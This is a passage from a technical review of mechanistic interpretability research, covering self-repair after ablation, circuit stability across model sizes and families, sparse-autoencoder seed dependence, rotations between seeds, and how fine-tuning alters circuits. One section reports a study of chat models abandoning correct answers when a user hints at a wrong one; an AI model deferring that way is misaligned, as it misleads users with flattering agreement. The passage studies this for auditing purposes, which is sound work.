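Performance may have survived these changes because of self-repair, in which later components compensate for the loss of an earlier one. Wang and colleagues observed this when they ablated all the name movers in GPT-2 small at once. The margin between the two names fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they called backup name movers, began copying the right name to the output.

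Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair by comparing a head's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the right token's logit, with what happens when they replace that output:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Self-repair was observed for many late heads on ordinary text, in several model families and sizes. It was usually incomplete, but it varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect.

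Some of the repair happens without a backup head. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, and layer normalization then scales up everything that remains. In the example above, if the right token's logit were 15 and the rest were scaled up by 2%, removing the head would change the logit by $0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.21$ instead of $-0.5$. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism might account for about 30% of the self-repair of direct effects.

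Copy-suppression heads also contribute to self-repair. They lower the logits of tokens that appeared earlier in the text and that the model is already predicting. Without the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so these heads suppress it less. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), two such heads account for 39% of the self-repair in GPT-2 small after its name movers are ablated.

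Dropout can't fully explain why models tolerate missing parts. Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 had learned this tolerance from dropout, but *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that one attention layer compensated for the loss of another even in models trained without dropout.

Tigges and colleagues consider it plausible that self-repair kept performance level, but they did not test this. Self-repair happens without any change to the weights, unlike a change of role during training. The two could be connected if backup heads compensate when a head weakens, leaving little training pressure to restore it. One could test this by ablating head (4,6) shortly before 30 billion tokens and checking whether the heads that compensate are the ones that later become name movers.

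Self-repair makes single ablations hard for an auditor to interpret. If removing a known name mover from a new version of a model has little effect, the head may have lost its role, or it may still have the role and a backup head may be compensating for its removal. Also measuring the head's direct effect can help distinguish these cases.

### What changes as models grow

Larger Pythia models used the same main types of head for the indirect-object task as Pythia-160M: name movers, copy-suppression heads and S-inhibition heads. The larger models' circuits also included duplicate-token heads, which the 160M circuit lacked.

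Circuits also grew with the model. The correlation between model size and the average number of components in the circuit was 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for the indirect-object and agreement tasks, and 0.6 for pronouns. Only the greater-than correlation is significant at the 5% level, because Pythia has just six sizes between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters, and a correlation across six points must exceed about 0.81 to be significant. Tigges and colleagues think larger models spread each role over more heads instead of making individual heads more specialised. If so, disabling one head would usually do less damage in a larger model.

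The set of components in a circuit was more stable during training in larger models. Tigges and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard index, smoothed over checkpoints. The set fluctuated most in the 70M and 160M models, and the pronoun circuit changed considerably even late in training.

Part of the advantage of larger models may come from the index itself, which falls more when one component is replaced in a small circuit. It drops to $9/11 = 0.82$ in a circuit of 10, but only to $49/51 = 0.96$ in a circuit of 50. The study also has no baseline from repeated analyses of a single checkpoint, so some of the fluctuation may be the kind of noise that Méloux and colleagues found in unchanged models.

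### Comparing model families

The same type of head can have different effects in different model families. In GPT-2 small, copy-suppression heads hurt performance on the indirect-object task by lowering the logit of the right answer, "Mary". In the Pythia models they help, because both names are already strong candidates when the heads act, and the heads mainly lower the one that occurs more often, "John". The heads suppress repeated names in both families, but an auditor who knew only GPT-2 would predict the wrong effect from ablating them in Pythia.

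Successor heads recur more widely. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) reports them in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters. The researchers tested heads on numbers, letters, days, months and similar sequences. They used the model's weights to calculate which logits a head would raise if it attended only to a given token, such as "Monday". The head passes for that token if it gives "Tuesday" a higher logit than any other day. A successor head must pass for more than half of the tokens tested.

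This score measures what a head would write, but not whether it attends to the right token in ordinary text. Gould and colleagues also examined natural text and found that successor heads help predict items such as the next number in a list. They found unrelated behaviours in the same heads too, so "successor head" describes only part of what these heads do.

The clearest evidence of a difference between families comes from Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*. They gave six models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?", which all six answered with at least 98% accuracy. They then swapped the two numbers to reverse the answer, and patched in each head's output from the original question. A score of 1 means patching the head fully restored the original answer's logit, and 0 means it had no effect.

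They also asked whether the answer was already visible in the residual stream before the strongest head's layer. They used principal component analysis (PCA) to plot the stream along the two directions in which it varied most, then checked whether "yes" and "no" questions formed separate groups.

| Model | Strongest head | Second strongest | Answer visible before that layer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.32 | 0.28 | No |
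| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.37 | 0.20 | No |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.33 | 0.17 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.22 | 0.13 | No |
| Llama3-8B | 0.23 | 0.09 | Yes |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.08 | 0.07 | Yes |

In all four Qwen models, the strongest head was 60 to 67% of the way through the network and seemed to write the answer into the residual stream. Pushing its output along the direction that separated "yes" from "no" shifted the model's answer. In Llama and Gemma, the strongest head seemed instead to amplify an answer that earlier layers had already computed. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that models can perform equally well without sharing a mechanism.

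The paper describes computation as less concentrated in single heads in Llama and Gemma than in Qwen. Its data support a difference between the families, but a less consistent one. Gemma fits the description, but Llama's strongest head stands out more from its second strongest than Qwen2.5-7B's does. The Qwen circuits also differ from each other in their wiring. The strongest link between two heads scored 0.40 in Qwen3-1.7B and only 0.02 in Qwen3-4B.

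The plots are a limited test, since an answer can be present in directions they don't show. A probe trained to find the answer would be more sensitive. Llama and Gemma were the two largest models in the study, so the effects of family and size can't be fully separated.

Broader surveys find that models agree more in their earliest layers than in deeper ones. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) matches heads to short programs that reproduce their attention patterns. The same basic programs, such as attending to a fixed position, appear in the earliest layers of four architectures, including GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3.2-3B. Later layers use and combine these programs in more varied ways.

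*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a few heads in the first two layers of several Llama and Qwen models whose removal damages performance on almost every task. Without one of them, Llama 3.1 8B answered every question in one coding test with the same function for testing prime numbers, and produced only repeated backticks in another. These heads tend to be among the last in their layer, which is surprising because training from scratch favours no particular order. If some of the models inherited weights from a common ancestor, their agreement would be weak evidence that separately trained models share this pattern.

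Models in the same family may resemble each other more than models from different families do. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) maps heads to eight functions used in reasoning and finds similar patterns in pairs of models from the Llama, Qwen3 and Yi families, but it compares them by eye.

As with different seeds, a head's index does not predict its role across model families. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers of 32 heads, so *LEMON* (2026) could compare heads at the same position, using a measure of attention that helps to detect hallucinations. For one hallucinated token, the correlation between the two models' heads was 0.04.

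### How far this is from frontier models

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues described frontier models as often having hundreds of layers and up to trillions of parameters. A model with a trillion parameters would be about 350 times the size of the largest one from which Tigges and colleagues extracted circuits, and about 80 times the size of the largest one with known successor heads. The tasks studied are also far simpler than those people give to frontier models. One task, for example, is to choose between two names, which even GPT-2 small can do and which requires only a single token as the answer. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks allow a wider range of algorithms and might show less agreement.

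Roles seem to become more complicated well before that scale. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues found that only a few heads directly affected the choice of name, as in GPT-2 small, but some of them did not attend to the names at all. Barez and colleagues note that the mechanism behind induction becomes more complex in models with more layers and MLP blocks.

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, found induction heads throughout Claude Haiku 3.5, a commercial model from Anthropic. Those in early layers often copy literally, as in small models, while many in later layers match related words rather than identical ones. One head matches rhymes. At "gleam", it attends to the line break after an earlier "dream" and raises the logit of another line break. The usual test for induction heads checks for exact repeats and can miss this behaviour, so an auditor relying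 on it might underestimate how common induction is in a larger model.

Luger and colleagues also found that a head's behaviour on varied text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. On other text, one head known for tracking line length also linked the two parts of years such as 1776, which the model splits into "1" and "776", and joined the pieces of long words. If such a head stopped tracking line length in the next version of the model, it might keep its other two roles, and a test on line length alone would not show this.

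Mixture-of-experts models are almost absent from this evidence. In these models, a component called a router sends each token to a few of many parallel MLP blocks, or experts. *Deconstructing Pre-training* (2026) notes that most interpretability research has studied fully trained models without experts. *What Gets Activated* (2026) identifies a gap in current knowledge about which experts activate and how consistently. Routing adds another way for roles to change. Even if an expert's computation stays the same between versions of a model, its role could change because the router sends it different tokens.

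## Do models share features where their neurons and heads differ?

Two models trained from different seeds can hold much the same information but spread it differently across their neurons and heads. Comparisons of whole layers support this, although the usual similarity score can be high even for layers that have little in common. It is harder to tell whether the models share individual features, because the standard tool for finding features gives different results when run twice on the same model.

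### Comparing whole layers

Later layers receive only the sum of what the heads add to the residual stream. Suppose one head in one model adds the vector (3, 1) at some position, while two heads in another model add (1, 1) and (2, 0). Neither of the two heads matches the one in the first model, but both streams change by (3, 1), so later layers receive the same information. Li and colleagues found something similar in image classifiers, where the subspaces agreed better than the units that spanned them.

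Comparing two residual streams requires a measure that doesn't depend on their coordinates, since training may leave the whole space rotated. Researchers often use centered kernel alignment (CKA). They run the same text through both models and store the activations in matrices $X$ and $Y$, with one row per token and each column shifted to average zero. Linear CKA is then

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

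where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In effect, CKA takes every pair of tokens, asks how similar each model's vectors for them are, and checks whether the two models agree. Rotating all of one model's vectors, or scaling them by the same factor, leaves these similarities in proportion, so CKA ignores both changes. It equals 1 when one set of activations is a rotated and rescaled copy of the other.

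*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* found that many middle-layer heads have no close match in other seeds. It also used CKA to compare the residual stream across seeds just after each attention block, and the stream was consistently more stable than the heads feeding into it. The optimizer made no major difference to the stream's stability, although weight decay had clearly raised the heads' stability scores. This would fit the suspicion that weight decay mainly changed how sharp the attention patterns were rather than what the heads passed on.

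The comparison between the residual stream and the heads is loose because it uses CKA for the stream and the cosine between attention patterns for the heads. A CKA of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean closer agreement than a cosine of 0.7.

CKA can also be high by chance. For two sets of unrelated random vectors with $d$ coordinates and $n$ tokens, it is roughly $d/(n+d)$. With 512 coordinates, this is 0.84 for 100 tokens and 0.05 for 10,000. Shuffling the tokens in one of the models gives a suitable baseline.

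Directions with large variance also dominate the CKA score, and more data doesn't fix this. Suppose two models share a single direction with a variance of 100, and each has 99 other directions with a variance of 1 that are unrelated to the other model's. Even with unlimited text, their CKA is $100^2/(100^2 + 99) \approx 0.99$. Two models can therefore get a high score while sharing little beyond their highest-variance direction. CKA can also understate similarity, because it is lower when two models hold the same information but scale some directions differently.

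### A measuring instrument with its own seed

A more detailed comparison has to find individual features, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder gives each feature an activation, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of these to zero. The common TopK design keeps only the $k$ largest activations for each token. The decoder multiplies each remaining activation by that feature's direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results to get the reconstruction $\hat h$. Training makes $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible.

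An SAE starts from random weights, so it has its own seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only this seed and kept the model, the data and its order fixed. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one, once by their encoder vectors and once by their decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained on an MLP block of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

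Even when Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia block, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these features were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could tell with 86.5% accuracy which texts activated it. The feature matched to it in the other SAE was unrelated, with a cosine similarity of 0.10. So an auditor who doesn't find a feature in one SAE can't conclude that the model lacks it.

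Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable figure in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, again changing only the SAE's seed. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a feature whose decoder direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with its own. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other 95 SAEs. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

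The average reappearance rate is also the expected share of one SAE's features that appear in another, so it can be compared with the figures from Paulo and Belrose.

| | Llama 3 8B | Pythia-160M | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Paulo and Belrose | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues |
| Activations | MLP output | MLP output | Residual stream |
| Features per SAE | 131,000 | 32,000 | 16,384 |
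| What must match | Encoder and decoder | Encoder and decoder | Decoder only |
| Features matched in a second SAE | 30% | 42% | About 75% |

Dictionary size probably explains part of the gap, because the overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose enlarged the SAE on the same Pythia block. The decoder-only rule is also easier to satisfy than a rule that requires the encoder to agree. Both studies found that requiring one-to-one pairs hardly matters. The location of the SAE doesn't explain the higher figure for GPT-2 either, because Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in GPT-2's residual stream than in its MLP blocks. Running both matching rules on the same SAEs at several sizes would show how much each difference contributes, but nobody has done this.

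Paulo and Belrose (2025) remarked that SAEs seem to diverge as scale increases. But their larger models also had larger SAEs, so the trend may have more to do with SAE size than with model size.

The share of unstable features also depends on the SAE's design. In experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues, an older type, which penalizes large activations instead of keeping a fixed number of them, had almost no unstable features. But it explained 83% of the variance in the model's activations, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE with a similar number of active features per token. More training reduced the unstable share only up to a point, and about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

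### Do the unstable features matter?

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much GPT-2 depends on stable and unstable features. They deleted randomly chosen stable features from the SAE's reconstruction, put the result back into the model and measured its loss, then did the same with four times as many unstable features. Deleting the unstable features raised the loss much less, even though there were enough of them to more than make up for their rarity. Unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens and stable ones on 0.44%.

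Automatic descriptions of unstable features also tended to concern spelling, such as words that start with "Tor", while stable features more often responded to phrases or grammatical roles, such as expressions of purpose like "so as to". These results are reassuring about ordinary text, but the test measured average damage. A feature behind a rare and dangerous behaviour would seldom fire and would barely affect the average, so an auditor shouldn't discard the unstable features on this evidence.

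Features that seldom reappear across SAE seeds may also be less arbitrary than their reappearance rates suggest. When the directions of many features lie in one plane, an SAE can describe points in that plane using many different sets of directions. SAEs trained from different seeds may therefore learn different sets, although the plane stays the same. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with 80 features in general positions and 20 confined to a plane. SAEs from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, while features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

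The unstable features of GPT-2 behave similarly. They occupy fewer dimensions than the stable ones and span nearly the same subspace from one SAE to another. Some of this overlap is expected by chance, because their effective dimension is still around 60% of the whole space, and a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the squared length of any direction. More convincingly, a classifier trained to recognize unstable features from their directions in one SAE worked almost as well on another. These results support the idea that one cause of seed dependence is that SAEs can learn different features within the same subspace, but they don't show that this accounts for every unstable feature.

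Whether a feature reappears also depends on the model, not only on the SAE. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable features largely disappeared. Many of the remaining features received descriptions that predicted their activity well, so a plausible description is poor evidence that a feature is real.

For practical use, they pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It had fewer unstable features than an ordinary SAE and explained about as much variance. An auditor who compares two models with pooled SAEs would have less noise, but would have to train several SAEs for each model.

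### One SAE on two models

Another way to keep the SAE's seed out of the comparison is to train one SAE on the first model and apply it unchanged to the second. McCann (2026) did this in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* with nine Pythia-70m models trained from different seeds, and with small transformers trained to match brackets. A third way is to use crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for two models together.

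The usual score is explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction's squared error to the variance of the activations. Always predicting the average activation scores 0. A reconstruction of the right length but at a right angle to the true vector has twice the squared error of that baseline and scores −1. On the Pythia models, when the SAE from one seed was applied to the others, its average score ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 depending on the layer, and it was below zero at every layer from the middle of the network onward.

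This failure can occur even when CKA is high. Suppose model A represents four tokens as (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and model B represents them as the same points after a quarter turn, which are (0, 2), (0, −2), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Their CKA is exactly 1. But a feature with the direction (1, 0) has an activation of 2 on the first token in model A and 0 in model B, where it fires on the fourth token instead. Model B contains the same information, but in different directions from the ones the SAE's encoder uses.

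If the two spaces differ by a rotation, one can find it by solving the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which asks for the rotation (or reflection) $R$ that brings one set of points as close as possible to another:

$$\min_{R^\top R = I} \lVert YR - X\rVert_F^2.$$

Expanding the square leaves only one term that depends on $R$, namely $-2\,\mathrm{tr}(R^\top Y^\top X)$. The solution comes from the singular value decomposition of $Y^\top X$, the same matrix that appears in the numerator of CKA:

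$$Y^\top X = U\Sigma V^\top \quad\Rightarrow\quad R = UV^\top.$$

In the example,

$$Y^\top X = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -2 \\ 8 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix},$$

and multiplying model B's first point, (0, 2), by $R$ gives (2, 0), as in model A. The feature then fires on the right token again.

McCann used a single batch of text to fit such a rotation for each pair of Pythia models. The table gives the range of averages over the layers.

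| Measure on another seed's activations | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Correlation of a feature's activations in the two models | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Features with a correlation above 0.5 | 0 to 8% | 15 to 51% |

McCann concludes that SAE features are universal up to a rotation, but only the first row supports this, and explained variance is a weak test. In the bracket-matching models, McCann fed the SAE random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. The SAE reconstructed the noise with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98, while real activations from another seed reached 0.98 to 0.99 after rotation. Most of the recovery may therefore show only that the rotation aligned the main directions of variance.

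The other two rows are more relevant to functional roles. After rotation, a typical feature fires on somewhat similar tokens in the two models, but in most layers fewer than half of the features correspond well. McCann trained the SAEs on only 65,536 tokens, while Gerasimov and colleagues used a billion. Better SAEs might transfer better, so these figures are a provisional estimate of how far the models share features.

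The fitted rotations look random. The distance between $R$ and the identity matrix, which leaves every vector in place, satisfies

$$\lVert R - I\rVert_F^2 = 2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R),$$

and a random rotation has a trace near zero. With $d = 512$ the expected distance is therefore $\sqrt{1024} = 32$, and the average was 31.99. The eigenvalues also followed the distribution for random rotations. This fits Elhage and colleagues' point that a model's behaviour doesn't depend on how its residual stream is rotated.

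### A result that doesn't fit

Another of McCann's findings is hard to reconcile with random rotations. McCann trained a separate SAE on each Pythia seed and found, without applying any rotation, that at least 99% of the features in the intermediate layers had a partner in another seed's SAE with a decoder cosine above 0.5. The best matches had an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93.

Shared features can't produce this if the spaces are randomly rotated. The cosine between a direction and its randomly rotated copy has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{512} \approx 0.044$. Each SAE had 4,096 features, and the largest of 4,096 such cosines would be about 0.16. McCann suggests that the decoders align while the encoders work in rotated coordinates. But a decoder has to reconstruct its own model's activations, so if these are rotated, its directions must be rotated too.

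A more likely explanation is that all the SAEs started from the same random weights and training moved them only a little. Their decoders would then resemble each other whatever the models had learned. The small amount of training data makes this more plausible, though McCann doesn't state how the SAEs were initialised. Paulo and Belrose warned that a shared seed probably explained the positive results of another study, which matched features between adjacent layers of Gemma 2. They had learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a large public collection, started from the same seed.

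McCann's code is public, so the question is easy to settle by giving each SAE a different seed. Another check is to rotate one decoder by $R$ before computing the cosines. Features that two models share should match after the rotation and not before it. Until someone does this, the 99% figure is not evidence of shared features, and it can't support McCann's wider argument that decoder similarity in earlier studies hid a failure of the encoders.

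### Steering another seed, and a later checkpoint

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. McCann built three from layer 3 of one Pythia seed, for example by subtracting the average activation on negative sentences from the average on positive sentences. When McCann added the same vectors to other seeds, they changed the predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as they did in the original seed.

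McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, which suggests that the vector pushes the other model the opposite way. The Pythia measurements don't show that, because they use KL divergence, which measures how much the predictions change but not in which direction. A randomly rotated vector would on average be at a right angle to the intended direction, not opposite to it. The safer reading is that a steering vector from another seed can strongly disrupt a model without steering it as intended.

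Vectors transferred better between the bracket-matching models when the models shared fixed input and output weights. A vector for nesting depth then worked almost equally well in all of them, presumably because the shared output weights keep the depth direction the same. A second vector needed about four times the strength. Rotating a vector by $R$ before adding it should help where the models share no weights, but the paper reports no result for this, and McCann's own summary, *Features of SAEs are universal*, lists it as a prediction.

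The coordinates also drift within a single run. When an SAE trained on one Pythia-70m checkpoint was applied to another (steps 3,000 and 143,000), its explained variance was −0.86, which a fitted rotation raised to 0.73. The distance of $R$ from the identity was 16.81, which by the formula above gives an average direction a cosine of about 0.72 with its old position, compared with almost zero between seeds. This result comes from one layer of one model, and McCann marks it as the most doubtful part of the work. The two checkpoints span nearly all of training, so closer ones should differ less.

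### Different architectures

A rotation cannot map between models of different widths, so researchers need more flexible ways to match their features. McCann cites work by Chen and colleagues, who fitted affine maps (a linear map plus a shift) between the residual streams of language models of different sizes. They used these maps to transfer an SAE from a small model to a larger one, then trained it further, which took much less computation than starting from scratch. This suggests that the two models organize some features alike, though a transferred SAE can be a useful starting point even if many of its individual features are wrong.

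Researchers can also match features between models with different architectures by comparing the features' activations on the same text. In a paper presented at ICLR 2025, Junxuan Wang and colleagues compared a transformer with Mamba this way and reported that most features had a similar counterpart. Mamba has nothing that corresponds to a transformer's attention heads, so this is direct evidence that features can recur where components don't. The comparison covers only what the features respond to, not their effect on the output.

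In 2024, Huh and colleagues went much further with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which predicts that as models become more capable, they converge on a common way of representing the world, even if some learn from images and others from text. They measured how much models agree on which items are most similar to each other, and found that agreement rose with capability. The highest agreement between image and language models was only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether this indicates strong alignment.

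Tests of the hypothesis that use CKA need a separate chance baseline for each model size. With 1,000 examples, two unrelated random representations have a CKA of about 0.34 if they have 512 coordinates and about 0.80 if they have 4,096, so larger models would seem to converge even if they had learned nothing in common. Scores based on nearest neighbours don't rise with width in this way, but they measure only whether two models group the same items together. An auditor would still have to find the directions that carry a given feature in the new model and test what they do.

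## What does fine-tuning do to existing roles?

Fine-tuning usually leaves components in their old roles and changes how strongly or when the model uses them. The evidence for this is good for a few narrow tasks but weaker for training on another model's reasoning, which may add new mechanisms.

### Comparing a model with its descendant

A fine-tuned model keeps the base model's component labels and starts from its weights, so researchers don't need a rule for matching components between the two. They can ablate the same head in both models, or move its output from one model into the other. Moving outputs between models trained from different seeds would be meaningless because their residual streams are rotated relative to each other.

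Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, found little sign that fine-tuning also rotates the residual stream. Zhou moved activations between the base and instruction-tuned models in five pairs, with and without first fitting the best rotation between them. The main result barely changed, at 1.615 logits with the rotation and 1.609 without it.

Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, use this continuity to split what each layer $\ell$ of a fine-tuned model adds to the residual stream:

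$$f^{\text{tuned}}_\ell(x) = f^{\text{base}}_\ell(x) + \big(f^{\text{tuned}}_\ell(x) - f^{\text{base}}_\ell(x)\big).$$

The first term is what the base model's layer would add given the same input, and the bracket is what fine-tuning contributes. The split is exact whatever fine-tuning does, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning builds new parts and leaves the old ones alone. For example, if fine-tuning had erased a layer's output, the bracket would cancel the first term.

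### A circuit that survived fine-tuning

The first detailed case comes from Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. They studied how Llama-7B keeps track of objects. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, for example "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ends with "Box F contains the". The model should continue with "apple". Path patching and pruning led to a circuit of 72 heads in four groups:

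1. Structure readers act at the first mention of the box's label and collect information about that part of the list.
2. Position detectors act at the label in the question and work out where in the list the object is.
3. Position transmitters carry this position to the last token.
4. Value fetchers, also at the last token, attend to the object at that position and raise its logit.

Prakash and colleagues then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B, replacing the output of each remaining head with its average. They left all MLP blocks in place, so the test covers only the heads.

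| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, all heads | Accuracy, 72 heads | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Not fine-tuned | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

LoRA is a lightweight form of fine-tuning that freezes each weight matrix and trains only a small correction to it. Random circuits of the same size had an accuracy of at most 0.01, so the old circuit still works in all three models. However, it explains only part of the improvement. In Goat, the circuit's 72 heads alone reach an accuracy of 0.73, less than half of the way from Llama's 0.66 to Goat's 0.82.

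Prakash and colleagues searched from scratch for circuits in the two models fine-tuned on arithmetic and found one with 175 heads in each. Each circuit contains 54 of the original 72 heads in the same groups, whereas randomly chosen heads would include about four. They concluded that fine-tuning keeps the old circuit and adds components to it.

The evidence for added components is weaker than the evidence that the old ones survive. Prakash and colleagues started with 90 heads in Llama and 200 in each arithmetic-tuned model before pruning, and these starting numbers explain most of the difference in circuit size. Many of the "added" heads may also have helped before fine-tuning. When Prakash and colleagues ran Goat's 175-head circuit in the original Llama, accuracy was 0.77, compared with 0.66 for the full model. They suspect that some heads outside the circuit make the right answer less likely.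 If so, fine-tuning might have improved Goat partly by weakening these heads, though Llama reached only 0.69 with FLoat's circuit.

Moving each group's output from one prompt to another also tested whether the group did the same job in all four models. Suppose the correct answer to one prompt is the third object in its list. If the position transmitters carry positions, moving their output into a second prompt should make the model name the third object there, even if the prompts share no objects or labels. The position and value-fetcher groups kept their functions after fine-tuning, and the value fetchers became more accurate. The structure readers did not respond to any of the tests, so the only evidence for their role is where they attend.

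### What cross-model patching can locate

Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching. They ran a prompt through Goat, a fine-tuned model, saved the outputs of one group of heads, and inserted them into Llama as it processed the same prompt. The value fetchers' outputs alone raised Llama's accuracy to Goat's level. The position transmitters' outputs also raised it substantially. Patching from FLoat gave similar results.

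These results show that Llama can use activations from its fine-tuned versions, but not that fine-tuning changed the value fetchers themselves. *Weight Patching* (2026) points out that activation patching identifies where information takes effect, which may differ from where the responsible weights are. Goat's value fetchers receive their input from other fine-tuned components. They also act almost directly on the output, so inserting their outputs is close to inserting the answer. Patching the position transmitters is more informative because it shows that part of the improvement arises before the value fetchers act.

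*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studies why chat models abandon a correct answer when the user hints at a wrong one, for example with "I think the answer is B." In three of five models, restoring the outputs that eight attention heads had without the hint reversed 69 to 92% of these changes. Doing the same with random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. Copying weights instead of activations would test the source of the changes more directly.

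Gupta and colleagues then copied the base model's query and output weights for the main heads into the chat model, which followed hints almost as often as before. Copying the early layers of a fine-tuned model into its base model made the base model follow hints more often. The difference between the models therefore doesn't lie in the main heads' query and output weights, and may lie partly in what those heads receive from earlier layers. An auditor who compared only the weights of the known heads could miss why the behaviour changed.

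### Do connections change more than components?

Llama could already do the box task fairly well before fine-tuning. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses five kinds of arithmetic problem that Pythia-1.4B mostly got wrong before fine-tuning. On addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, fine-tuning raised Pythia's accuracy from 18% to about 80%.

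They used EAP-IG to extract a circuit before fine-tuning and at ten checkpoints during it, keeping the top 5% of connections each time. Their measure of change is the average turnover from one checkpoint to the next, relative to the size of the original circuit:

$$\text{change rate} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n}{n\,N_0}.$$

Here $c_i$ counts the connections that enter or leave the circuit in the $i$-th of $n$ intervals between checkpoints, and $N_0$ is the number of connections in the circuit before fine-tuning. The same formula applies to nodes, which are attention heads and MLP blocks. Connections changed two to three times as much as nodes in the three tasks the paper discusses in most detail. They also changed more than nodes under full fine-tuning, under three methods that need fewer resources, and in two larger models. The changes shrank as training went on.

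Wang, Hu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly rewires circuits, which contrasts with the account by Prakash and colleagues. But a node stays in the circuit as long as any of its connections does, so connections would tend to change more than nodes even without real rewiring. If a circuit has 100 connections and 20 of them are replaced by 20 others between the same nodes, the change rate is 40% for connections (20 lost plus 20 gained) and 0% for nodes. Noise alone could cause such replacements among connections near the 5% cut-off. Wang, Hu and colleagues measured how much circuits changed when they altered the test problems, but they didn't compare this with the changes during fine-tuning.

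A training experiment gives better evidence that the changed connections matter. Wang, Hu and colleagues gave LoRA extra capacity in the five layers where connections had changed most. On addition and subtraction up to 300, this raised accuracy to 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they chose the five layers at random. On the other four tasks, the advantage ranged from 0.5 to 10.5 percentage points. Extra capacity seems to help more in these layers, though the two versions may also have used different learning rates.

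Prakash and colleagues ran the original circuit in their fine-tuned model, but this study doesn't report doing the same, so it can't show that the old connections stopped working. Both studies found that most components in the circuit before fine-tuning are still in it afterwards.

### How much of a circuit survives different kinds of training?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers, while reinforcement learning (RL) rewards good answers that the model writes itself. Several studies have found that RL does less damage to earlier abilities than SFT. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) looked for an explanation in the circuits of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct before and after training on science questions. They found each circuit by identifying the attention heads that change the model's answer when given activations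 from an altered question.

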